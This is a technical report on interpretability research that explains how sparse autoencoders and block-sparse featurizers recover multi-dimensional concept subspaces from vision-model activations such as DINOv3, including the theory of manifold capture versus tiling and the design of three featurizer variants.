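# Unsupervised recovery of meaningful subspaces in image models with multi-dimensional sparse features

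## Background: image-model activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network that processes images turns each picture into long lists of numbers, called activations, with no explanation of what they represent. Interpretability researchers try to describe these activations in terms a person can understand. One popular set of tools, sparse featurizers, learns a large dictionary of parts from the activations and then expresses each activation as a sum of a few parts. A part is a single direction in the space of activations in older featurizers, but it can be a small subspace with several dimensions in newer ones. A leading example of the newer kind is the block-sparse featurizer, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained on three image models in *Structuring Sparsity*.

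These featurizers find subspaces without being given a list of concepts. A subspace may represent rabbit ears, something no one has a word for, or an incoherent mix. Telling these cases apart requires further evidence, as does working out how a concept such as a rabbit is spread over several subspaces.

### From a picture to 196 vectors

Much of that evidence comes from vision transformers, a network design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The network cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches P pixels wide, giving N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel photograph cut into 16-pixel-wide patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

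Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. In ViT-B, the "Base" size of the design, the resulting vector also has 768 numbers, but this is a coincidence, as the "Large" size, ViT-L, uses 1,024. ViT-B then passes the vectors through 12 layers. In each layer, a self-attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from all the other vectors to each patch's vector, and then a small network processes each vector separately. The vectors keep the same number of entries throughout, so the last layer outputs 196 vectors of 768 numbers, one per patch. The rest of this report focuses mainly on these patch activations. The network also carries a class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image.

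Because of self-attention, the final vector for a patch on a rabbit's ear can carry information from beyond the patch's 256 pixels. It can reflect that the ear belongs to a rabbit, that the light comes from the left, and that the patch lies near the top of the frame. A single vector therefore probably holds several concepts, and a tool that separates them would be useful.

DINOv3, one of four models that come up repeatedly, is a family of vision networks from Meta. The version that Fel and colleagues study most is its ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from images alone, partly by matching different crops of a picture and partly by predicting the representations of hidden patches. The team trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on data that included 1,689 million images selected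 from public Instagram posts, then distilled it by training smaller networks to imitate it. During long training runs, the large model's patch vectors became noisier and less local, so the team added a loss term that pulls the similarities between patches back towards those of an earlier, cleaner version of the same model. Smooth maps of a concept across an image are therefore partly due to DINOv3 and partly due to the featurizer.

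InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) is a 2014 convolutional network well known to interpretability researchers for its early-layer neurons that respond to curves. CLIP learns from images paired with captions. SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) generates images from a text prompt.

### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The standard starting assumption about activations is the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that an activation is a sum of several directions, each of which encodes one concept. The activation for a patch of brown fur would be some amount of a "brown" direction plus some amount of a "fur" direction, and a linear function of the activation would measure either amount.

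A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network trained on more than a billion images may well need to represent more concepts than that. It can do so by using directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions, and the overlaps cause little confusion if only a few concepts are present in any one patch. This packing is called superposition. Bhalla and colleagues use a general definition, under which superposition occurs whenever the concepts' dimensions add up to more than the network has. Superposition leaves single coordinates of the vector without a dependable meaning. Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual method for finding the main directions in data, cannot undo the packing because it returns at most 768 perpendicular directions.

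A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo it with a much larger dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on DINOv3, an activation x goes through two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - c_{\mathrm{dec}}) + c_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + c_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

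The encoder, W_enc, produces the code z, a list with one number per dictionary entry, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder, W_dec, then rebuilds the activation. Its columns are the atoms, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of atoms weighted by the code, plus a constant offset. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets (the two c terms) to make this loss small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

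The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes large codes, which drives most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. The DINOv3 study used 16,384 atoms for activations of 1,024 numbers and trained on 100 million patches.

The loss rewards describing each activation accurately with few features, but it has no term for whether those features are meaningful. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description will use the network's own concepts, but this needs testing.

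### What single directions already find in image models

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE on patch activations from CLIP and looked at the images that most strongly activated each atom. One atom responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and crumpled metal. The same search in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, found no reliable counterpart to either. They attribute the difference to captions, from which CLIP learned things about the world that images alone do not teach. The features a featurizer can find therefore depend on what the network learned.

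Hand-picked atoms are weak evidence on their own. The DINOv3 study measured how well single atoms match labelled object classes. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the class labels. They then tested the atoms on ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have outlined the objects and assigned them to 150 classes. For each class, they found the atom whose activation best predicted which patches belonged to it, and scored that atom by average precision, which reaches 1 when every patch of the class ranks above every other patch.

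| Method | Classes whose best feature reaches average precision 0.3 | Mean average precision | Share of variance left unreconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 3% | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| PCA | 8% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Standard SAE | 42% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 45% | 0.32 | 0.70 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, so that the earliest atoms capture the most general features. Both SAEs beat the older methods by a wide margin, though more than half the classes still had no atom that met a modest threshold. Reconstruction accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the components are meaningful, since PCA reconstructed the activations best but found few of the classes, while the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed them worst and found the most.

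Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested for broader categories, using class tokens from DINOv2 instead of patches. They checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a feature make up a group in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Of 491,520 SAE features across all layers, 479 covered more than 99% of such a group, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the network's own 61,440 coordinates. A feature that fires for a single class automatically gets a perfect score, so it is more informative to count the features that exactly match a group of several classes. Layer 36 alone had 90 of these, far more than expected by chance but a tiny fraction of the SAE's features, and the groups they matched included whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

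### Why one direction may be too few

All these results treat a concept as present to a greater or lesser degree, but many concepts also vary in kind. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a willow, and still be a tree. A rabbit varies at least as much, and image patches also differ in which part of the rabbit they show.

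Suppose a network encodes the orientation of a curve, an angle θ, as the point (cos θ, sin θ). These points form a circle, which is one-dimensional because θ alone determines each point. However, a circle does not fit on a straight line, so the network needs two directions to represent it. The first direction gives only cos θ, which is zero at both 90° and 270°, so it cannot distinguish these two opposite orientations. Adding the second direction, sin θ, removes the ambiguity.

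A subspace is the flat set of all points reachable by adding multiples of a few fixed directions, here the plane. The manifold is the curved set inside it where the activations fall, here the circle. A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the subspace it spans. A sphere is two-dimensional but spans three dimensions, and a helix, the example in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), is one-dimensional but also spans three. An SAE has only single directions available, so it covers such a curve with many atoms that each respond to a short stretch, which is known as tiling. A featurizer whose parts are subspaces could in principle represent the whole curve with one part.

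In practice, "manifold" here means a curved, low-dimensional shape that the activations for one concept appear to lie on. Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a smooth surface with specific local properties, and Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that whether real activations meet that definition is an open problem.

None of this proves that "rabbit" is a multi-dimensional concept. A network could instead have one direction for rabbits and separate directions for brown, small and fluffy, and add them as needed. This is quite plausible for attributes that apply to many objects, such as brown, which also describes bears and furniture. It is less plausible for position along an ear, which makes sense only when there is an ear. *Into the Rabbit Hull (2025)* proposes that a patch's activation is a mixture of landmarks from several regions, such as rabbit among the animals, brown among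 the colours and fluffy among the textures. The natural unit would then be the region of animals, with "rabbit" as one landmark inside it. Finding out which of these divisions a featurizer produces requires inspecting the features it learns.

### What "without labels" covers

In this field, "unsupervised" means that the featurizer's training loss uses activations and reconstructions but no object labels. Researchers can still use labels afterwards to test the trained featurizer. For example, the DINOv3 study used ADE20K's classes only after the SAEs were trained. Fel and colleagues similarly pick the subspace that best detects each ImageNet class.

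Picking the dictionary entry that best matches a class gives the labels some influence over the result. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries, some will fit a class by luck, so a comparison such as Olson and colleagues' random vectors is useful.

"Unsupervised" also doesn't specify how the underlying network was trained. CLIP and SDXL both learned from images with text, so human descriptions shaped their activations. DINOv3 learned without text, but people still chose its images. A tenth of its training used batches drawn purely from ImageNet-1k, which people had assembled class by class. If a featurizer finds subspaces in DINOv3 that match ImageNet classes, the labels played no direct part, but the selection of images may have helped.

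### Recovered, coherent, nameable

Evidence about a learned subspace can bear on three separate matters, and a good result on one does not carry over to the others.

Recovery concerns whether the featurizer found a subspace that was really there. Assessing it properly requires knowing the true subspaces, which is possible with artificial data but only partly possible with a real network. Low reconstruction error is not enough to show recovery. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the activations somewhere in its code, but may still spread one shape over many atoms.

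A subspace is coherent if the patches that activate it have something in common and, when it has several dimensions, neighbouring positions inside it correspond to similar image content. Researchers can check this on a real network without knowing its true internal structure. A subspace that activates for both ears and car tyres is incoherent, even if it helps reconstruction.

Whether a person can name a feature is a separate question, and names are easy to get wrong. Stevens, Chao and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a counterpart to CLIP's Brazil atom and found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its strongest activations across ImageNet were on lamps. Anyone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have confidently misnamed it. A subspace can also be meaningful but have no existing name. The DINOv3 study's larger aim is to find traits in scientific images that no one has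 yet catalogued, and a subspace that tracked such a trait perfectly would score badly against every existing set of labels.

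## Why single directions divide a continuous concept

An SAE has to divide a curved concept among several atoms. Bhalla and colleagues described the ways it can do this and asked when a person could interpret the result.

### Activations as sums of points

Their theory rests on a model of activations that they call the additive mixture of manifolds. The network has a large stock of manifolds, and any one activation x is the sum of one point from each of a few of them:

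$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here S is the small set of manifolds that contribute to that activation. For a patch of a rabbit's ear, x might be a point whose position on an ear manifold encodes how far up the ear the patch lies, plus a point on a lighting manifold. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line from the origin), choosing a point means choosing an amount of one direction, and the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

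Subspace clustering, an older family of methods, assigns each data point to exactly one subspace. This is wrong under the additive model, because the ear patch belongs to both the ear manifold and the lighting manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a working model that allows exact definitions, and they state that they are not claiming networks satisfy it. Fel and colleagues design their featurizers around the same model and also treat it as a hypothesis.

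### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within some error ε. The group may contain at most one atom per dimension the manifold spans, so a circle gets at most two. The atoms are like the axes of a street map, which stay the same while the coordinates vary from place to place.

Shattering is closer to a clock face with one atom per hour. As the activation moves round the circle from two o'clock to three, the two o'clock atom switches off and the three o'clock atom switches on. The number of atoms depends on the size of the manifold rather than on how many dimensions it spans. Bhalla and colleagues compare these atoms to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular place.

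Under dilution, several atoms are active at each point on the manifold, and the set of active atoms changes gradually from one point to the next. The atoms cover each stretch redundantly, and there are often ten times as many atoms as dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference appears when someone interprets the atoms. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the same team, gives an example from a language model in which one atom is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another responds to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the atoms are at opposite ends of a single temperature scale.

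### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture happens. Take a manifold that lies in a b-dimensional subspace, possibly shifted away from the origin, and suppose that the dictionary contains b atoms that span exactly this subspace. Let μ be the largest overlap, measured as absolute cosine similarity, between any two atoms in the dictionary. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2b-1}$$

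and the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, then an idealized encoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

The limit on reconstruction error excludes an SAE that ignores the manifold. The requirement of b matching atoms concerns sparsity. With fewer than b active atoms, the SAE can't reach every point in the subspace, and with more than b, it can start assigning different regions to different atoms. The limit on μ, known as incoherence, makes the description unique, because otherwise the SAE could swap in other atoms pointing in nearly the same directions without losing accuracy.

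The proof compares the SAE's code with the ideal code that uses only the b matching atoms. Both codes reconstruct almost the same vector, so their difference must decode to nearly zero. Atoms that barely overlap can't cancel one another unless their weights are tiny. The SAE must therefore put little weight on atoms outside the group, and deleting them barely changes the reconstruction. The bound has 1 − (2b − 1)μ in its denominator, so the guarantee becomes useless as the overlap μ approaches 1/(2b − 1).

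Incoherence is a strict condition. For a circle, b is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so any two atoms must be more than 70.5° apart. A plane has room for only two such atoms. A dictionary that tiles a circle with 24 evenly spaced atoms has neighbours 15° apart, with a cosine of 0.97, so it violates the theorem's condition. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary leads to capture, but gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

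The encoder is idealized too. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant of the matching pursuit procedure that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) built into an SAE. Matching pursuit picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. The orthogonal version also refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far at each step. A standard SAE chooses all its atoms in a single pass, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to it.

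### Why training might favour tiling

Fel and colleagues argue that an SAE's training will push it away from capture because its sparsity budget counts atoms. Describing a point on the manifold faithfully takes b atoms, but approximating it takes only one atom that fits the small neighbourhood around it. As the budget tightens, the best solution is to cover the manifold with many of these local atoms. Fel and colleagues explain the curve detectors in InceptionV1 this way.

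On the 24-atom circle, no point is more than 7.5° from an atom, so a single active atom leaves at most sin²(7.5°), or 1.7%, of the point's squared length unexplained. Capture would remove this small error but would usually need two active atoms.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added atoms, levelling off only after dozens. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 atoms. Atoms used this way are unavailable for rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, which included a single common manifold alongside ordinary one-direction features, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features.

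However, Michaud and colleagues found that the SAEs stopped tiling when the points varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs then settled on about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each sign, since an SAE's code can't be negative. The researchers consider this arguably their most important observation, because features in real networks do seem to vary in intensity. An ear can presumably be more or less strongly present in a patch, so SAEs trained on image models may not tile such features.

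Their only result from an image model was ambiguous. In an SAE with 7,680 atoms trained on InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of atoms had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Tiling would produce such neighbours, but they could also be plain duplicates, which the training loss does little to discourage.

### A test with known manifolds

To see which regime trained SAEs fall into, Bhalla and colleagues generated artificial activations from 48 known manifolds: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled them all to the same typical size. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise.

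They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, varying k, the number of atoms allowed to be active at once, from 3 to 25. To test how well an SAE captured a given manifold, they kept only the few atoms whose directions best explained the manifold's known contribution and measured how much of that contribution remained. They repeated this with slightly more and slightly fewer atoms than the manifold has dimensions.

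Capture peaked near k = 4, the true number of active manifolds. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, which is messier than the clock-face version of shattering. At higher k, many redundant atoms fired for each point, as in dilution.

The peak at four active atoms is a little odd. These manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once should take ten or eleven active atoms. Four atoms allow only one per manifold, so the peak must be the best available compromise rather than complete capture. The test was also fairly easy. The 48 manifolds span 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so there was no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition. A real network probably poses a harder problem.

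### Regrouping the atoms afterwards

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many atoms, it may still be possible to work out which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many interacting two-state particles. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record only whether each atom is on (+1) or off (−1). Call these states s.
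2. Fit a probability distribution to the recorded patterns:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

3. Discard the h terms, which account for how often each atom fires, and keep the couplings J. A positive coupling means that two atoms tend to fire together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other, once the states of all the other atoms are taken into account.
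4. Ignore the signs and use a standard community-detection algorithm to sort the atoms into groups with strong couplings.
5. Run PCA on each group's codes, and accept the group if a few components account for most of the variation.

Fitting all the couplings jointly improves on simple correlation, because two atoms may be correlated only through a third. The couplings are positive within a captured manifold, whose atoms all fire together, and negative within a shattered one, whose atoms fire on different inputs. Either pattern gives a well-defined group, so step 4 has to ignore the signs.

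Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings, which blurs the groups. This is the method's main weakness, since Bhalla and colleagues also find dilution in SAEs trained on a real network. They describe recovery after training as "possible but unreliable", a workaround until featurizers use geometric objects as their basic parts. Even on the artificial data, the groups were cleanest at k between about 8 and 16, while capture peaked at k = 4.

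A second weakness arises when concepts occur together in the world. If rabbits usually appear on grass, rabbit atoms and grass atoms may be strongly coupled even though they belong to different manifolds. The joint fit removes indirect links but can't remove a direct one like this. Tests on the artificial data did not cover this problem, because the active manifolds were chosen at random each time.

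### The real data come from a language model

All of the paper's natural data come from layer 19 of one language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The paper, including its appendices, has no experiments on image models. It therefore gives a good reason to look for divided manifolds in vision, but no evidence that they exist there.

The language results are still informative about SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues studied nine concepts, including temperature, colour, the days of the week and calendar years, mostly by filling in a fixed sentence with different values. Across five types of SAE, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving with more atoms, well past the number its dimensions would require. For calendar years, some atoms fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others represented the decade. Different SAEs learned quite different atoms, but their codes for points on the same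 manifold had very similar geometry. This suggests that the manifold is present in the network and the SAE determines how it is divided into atoms.

These sentences share a template, so they differ in one variable and almost nothing else, but two image patches of a rabbit's ear can differ in position, lighting, fur and background all at once.

### Every featurizer assumes a geometry

The division of manifolds is one case of a more general problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of SAE can isolate only concepts arranged in a particular way. In a ReLU SAE, an atom is on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat cut separates that concept from everything else. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, instead assumes that concepts differ in angle and all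 have the same number of dimensions.

"Unsupervised recovery of meaningful subspaces in image models with multi-dimensional sparse features" tested the assumption about dimensions on five artificial clusters, ranging from 6 to 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so no small k reached 80% for all five.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose atoms respond to an activation's distance from learned prototype points. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, it had the most class-specific atoms of the four SAEs they compared, with a perfect match for classes such as tench and gas pump. It also found dogs' ears, eyes and snouts. These results are direct evidence from an image model that the choice of featurizer changes which concepts are recovered.

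SpaDE would work poorly under the additive model, though. Bhalla and colleagues show that prototypes fitted to sums of manifolds represent whole combinations and can't isolate their parts. With ten positions along an ear and ten directions of light, SpaDE would need prototypes for a hundred combinations, and none would represent the ear alone. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

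Block-sparse featurizers assume that concepts add together and that each one fits inside a flat subspace with few dimensions. Fel and colleagues note that the second assumption is stronger than requiring each concept to lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because even a one-dimensional curve can wind through many directions. They expect trained networks to avoid such curves, since large subspaces would overlap and interfere with each other. If a network did wind a curve through thirty directions, a featurizer with three-dimensional blocks would have to divide it among many blocks, much as an SAE divides a circle among many atoms.

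## How featurizers learn subspaces without labels

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) limits the number of active blocks, each containing b directions, whereas an SAE limits the number of active atoms. A BSF can place a point exactly on a circle with one block, the same number it needs to place the point roughly, which removes the main reason for tiling.

### Code, blocks and decoder

Fel and colleagues write an activation x as a row of d numbers, with d = 768 for DINOv3's ViT-B. A linear encoder turns it into a code z of G × b numbers, which the featurizer cuts into G blocks of b numbers each. Block g has its own decoder D_g, a matrix with b rows of d numbers, and these rows are the block's directions. The reconstruction adds up what the active blocks contribute:

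$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here S is the set of active blocks. Each contribution z_g D_g is a point in the subspace that the rows of D_g span.

In the simplest version, the featurizer chooses S by computing the norm of each block's code, ‖z_g‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero, a step written Π_k. It doesn't restrict the entries within the blocks it keeps, so the code is sparse across blocks but dense within each one it keeps.

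Suppose an activation has four coordinates, x = (3, 4, 1, 0), and there are two blocks, one spanning the first two coordinates and the other spanning the last two. If the encoder copies the coordinates, the codes are (3, 4) and (1, 0), with norms 5 and 1. With k = 1, the model keeps only the block with the larger norm, so the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0, 0), which misses only the 1.

Real featurizers are much larger. One setting within the range of sizes that Fel and colleagues tried has G = 32,768, b = 3 and k = 32. Its code for each patch has 98,304 numbers, and all but 96 are zero.

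With b = 1, each block is a single direction, its norm is the absolute value of one number, and the BSF becomes a TopK SAE that allows negative codes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* uses this case as its SAE baseline, so that only the block size differs. For a fair comparison, one must also state whether the models are matched by active features or by active coefficients. Thirty-two active blocks of three directions match an SAE with 32 active atoms by the first measure and one with 96 by the second.

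### What training rewards

Fel and colleagues use no labels at any step. They first rescale the activations to an average length of √d, then make three training passes through them in batches of 8,192. For each batch, they encode the activations, select blocks, decode, and adjust the matrices to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A block that is never selected would never improve, so an extra loss term trains the k next-ranked blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

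The directions in a block become related during training because the featurizer selects them together. Suppose a block has one direction useful for ears and another useful for car tyres. Each ear patch would use one of its k selections on this block, but the tyre direction would contribute little to the reconstruction. A block with two ear directions would reconstruct more of the patch with the same selection, so training tends to favour it.

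This pressure can fail when a block has more dimensions than a concept needs. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that three-dimensional blocks trained on artificial data could each represent as many as three unrelated one-dimensional concepts. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions to match each concept to a block of its own size, but none of their four selection schemes worked. Larger blocks tended to have larger norms and were selected too often. Dividing each norm by √b overcorrected, and the one-dimensional blocks dominated. An assignment with a lower loss existed, but once a block had learned a concept, moving that concept to another block would have raised the loss for a long stretch of training. For now, the researcher picks a single block size b for the whole dictionary.

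### Why the codes keep their signs

The ReLU in a standard SAE makes every code non-negative, so a block that used it could represent only part of its subspace. The first block in the example could still produce (3, 4), but not (−3, 4) or (3, −4), because it could add only non-negative amounts of its two directions. The points it could produce form a cone, which here is a quarter of the plane. With three perpendicular directions, the cone would be an eighth of the space.

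Spreading the directions further apart widens the cone, but b directions with non-negative weights always cover less than half of a b-dimensional subspace. A circle of curve orientations centred on the origin would therefore need at least three two-dimensional blocks, which would again split the concept across blocks. BSFs drop the ReLU for this reason, and Fel and colleagues report that removing it mattered for every variant they built.

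When codes are signed, a map of a block's norm alone can't distinguish a variant of a concept from its opposite. For example, the codes (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5, so telling them apart requires their coordinates.

### Where a penalty on blocks comes from

Fel and colleagues derive the choice of a few whole blocks from assumptions about how activations arise. They assume that the dictionary D is known, that an activation is a sum of block contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that each block is active with probability q, independently of the others. An inactive block's code is exactly zero, while an active block's code is equally likely to be anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of volume V. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, after the spike of probability at zero and the flat slab over the ball.

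The aim is to find the most probable code given x. An inactive block adds log(1 − q) to the log-probability of the code, and an active one adds log q − log V. If n(z) of the G blocks are active, the total is

$$\log p(z) = G\log(1-q) - n(z)\,\log\!\Big(\frac{(1-q)\,V}{q}\Big)$$

The Gaussian noise contributes −‖x − zD‖²/2σ², apart from a constant. Adding the two expressions, flipping the sign and multiplying by σ² gives the problem to solve:

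$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, n(z), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{(1-q)\,V}{q}\Big)$$

The penalty depends only on how many blocks are active, not on what is inside them. A block should switch on only if it reduces the first term by more than λ. In the four-number example, the first block reduces it by 12.5 and the second by 0.5. With q = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and a ball of radius 10, λ is about 2, so the first block switches on and the second stays off. Rarer concepts and noisier activations increase λ.

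The exact penalty for activating a block shouldn't be taken too seriously. It comes from comparing a probability (the spike) with a density (the slab), so it changes with the code's units. Fel and colleagues note that the shape of the slab isn't essential either. A Gaussian slab gives the same count plus a penalty on the squared size of the active codes, and a suitable Laplace slab replaces the count with the sum of the block norms.

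The other assumptions matter more. The derivation assumes that concepts are independent, which real ones such as rabbits and grass aren't always, and that each concept fits in a b-dimensional subspace. It also takes the dictionary as given, so it gives the best code for the right subspaces but doesn't show that training will find those subspaces.

Even with the right dictionary, the problem is NP-hard in general. There are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 32 blocks from 32,768, and a featurizer has to choose in one pass.

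### Three approximations

Fel and colleagues built three BSFs that share the decoder and differ in how they produce the code:

$$z = \begin{cases} \Pi_k(xW + c) & \text{Vanilla} \\[2pt] \Pi_k(\gamma\, x D^\top), \quad D_g D_g^\top = I_b & \text{Grassmannian} \\[2pt] \mathrm{sh}_\theta(xW + c) & \text{Group Lasso} \end{cases}$$

The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder (W and the offset c) separately from its decoder D, and at the size given above, W and D have about 75 million numbers each. Learning them separately lets the encoder discount directions that a block shares with others, but it also makes the norms less reliable. Suppose training shrank the second block's decoder in the example to a sixth of its size and made its encoder six times larger. The block would contribute the same vector as before, but its norm would be 6 instead of 1. It would then be selected instead of the first block,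 and the reconstruction would be (0, 0, 1, 0), with a squared error of 25 instead of 1.

Fel and colleagues cap the overall size of each decoder block to limit such drift. The cap still allows a small decoder to be paired with a large code, so the robotics featurizers multiply each block's norm by the size of its decoder before ranking. They also rank across a whole batch during training, so one activation can use more than k blocks if another uses fewer.

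In the Grassmannian BSF, the encoder is the decoder's transpose, and the directions within each block must be perpendicular and have length one. (A Grassmannian is the space of all subspaces of a given dimension.) A block's norm is then the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace, up to the shared scale factor γ. The model also has half as many parameters. Ordinary training steps gradually make the directions less perpendicular, so the training procedure makes them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

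The drawback is that the encoder is fixed and can't correct for overlap between blocks. Some overlap is unavoidable, because 98,304 directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. If the example had a third block spanning the first and third coordinates, its code would be (3, 1), with a norm of about 3.2. With k = 2, the featurizer would then keep the first and third blocks and drop the second. With γ = 1, their sum would be (6, 4, 1, 0), which counts the 3 twice, whereas the first two blocks would have reconstructed x perfectly. Changing γ can't fix this, because it scales every block equally. A Vanilla encoder could learn to make the third block less sensitive to the first coordinate, but that correction would apply to all activations, including those where the first block is off.

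Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the selection step instead. Their Tournament Top-K goes down the ranking and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already accepted, so in the example it would skip the third block and take the second. If two blocks keep competing and their overlap rises above a higher threshold, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other. The contests begin only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks that overlap early in training later come to represent different concepts. They designed the rule to reduce block splitting, which they had found in ordinary Grassmannian BSFs.

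The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed k. It shortens every block's code by a threshold θ, and removes the block if nothing is left:

$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(z_g) = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g\rVert_2},\, 0\Big)\, z_g$$

With θ = 1, the code (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), and the code (1, 0) becomes (0, 0). Each block learns its own threshold, and the loss includes λ times the sum of the block norms as a smoother substitute for counting blocks. A cluttered patch can therefore use more blocks than a patch of plain sky.

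But the codes that remain active are distorted. With the same threshold, a code of norm 5 loses a fifth of its length and a code of norm 2 loses half. The decoder can correct for the average shrinkage, but not for strong and weak codes at once. The number of active blocks is also hard to control through λ, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when the count exceeds a target. They call this a practical device and leave a more principled schedule to future work.

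### The axes inside a block are arbitrary

In the example, the first block's axes were the first two coordinates, and its code was (3, 4). Now rotate the axes within the same plane so that they point along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and rotate the encoder to match. The new code is

$$(3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8,\;\; -3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6) = (5, 0)$$

The norm is still 5, and the reconstruction is still 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Only the coordinates have changed, but anyone reading them one at a time would draw different conclusions, because the second "feature" has a value of 4 in one version and is absent in the other.

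Any rotation of any block leaves the reconstruction, the selection and the penalty unchanged, so the loss is the same for every such choice of axes. Two training runs could therefore learn the same subspace with different coordinates. The unit that a BSF learns is the subspace, and a single row of D_g need not be meaningful on its own.

Fel and colleagues therefore ignore the learned axes when they interpret a block. They collect its contributions z_g D_g over the patches where it is active and run PCA on them. The principal components serve as new axes, ordered by how much the contributions vary along each one. This gives two readings:

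- The block norm shows where the concept is present and how strongly, as an SAE's activation does. They draw it as a single-colour heat map over the image.
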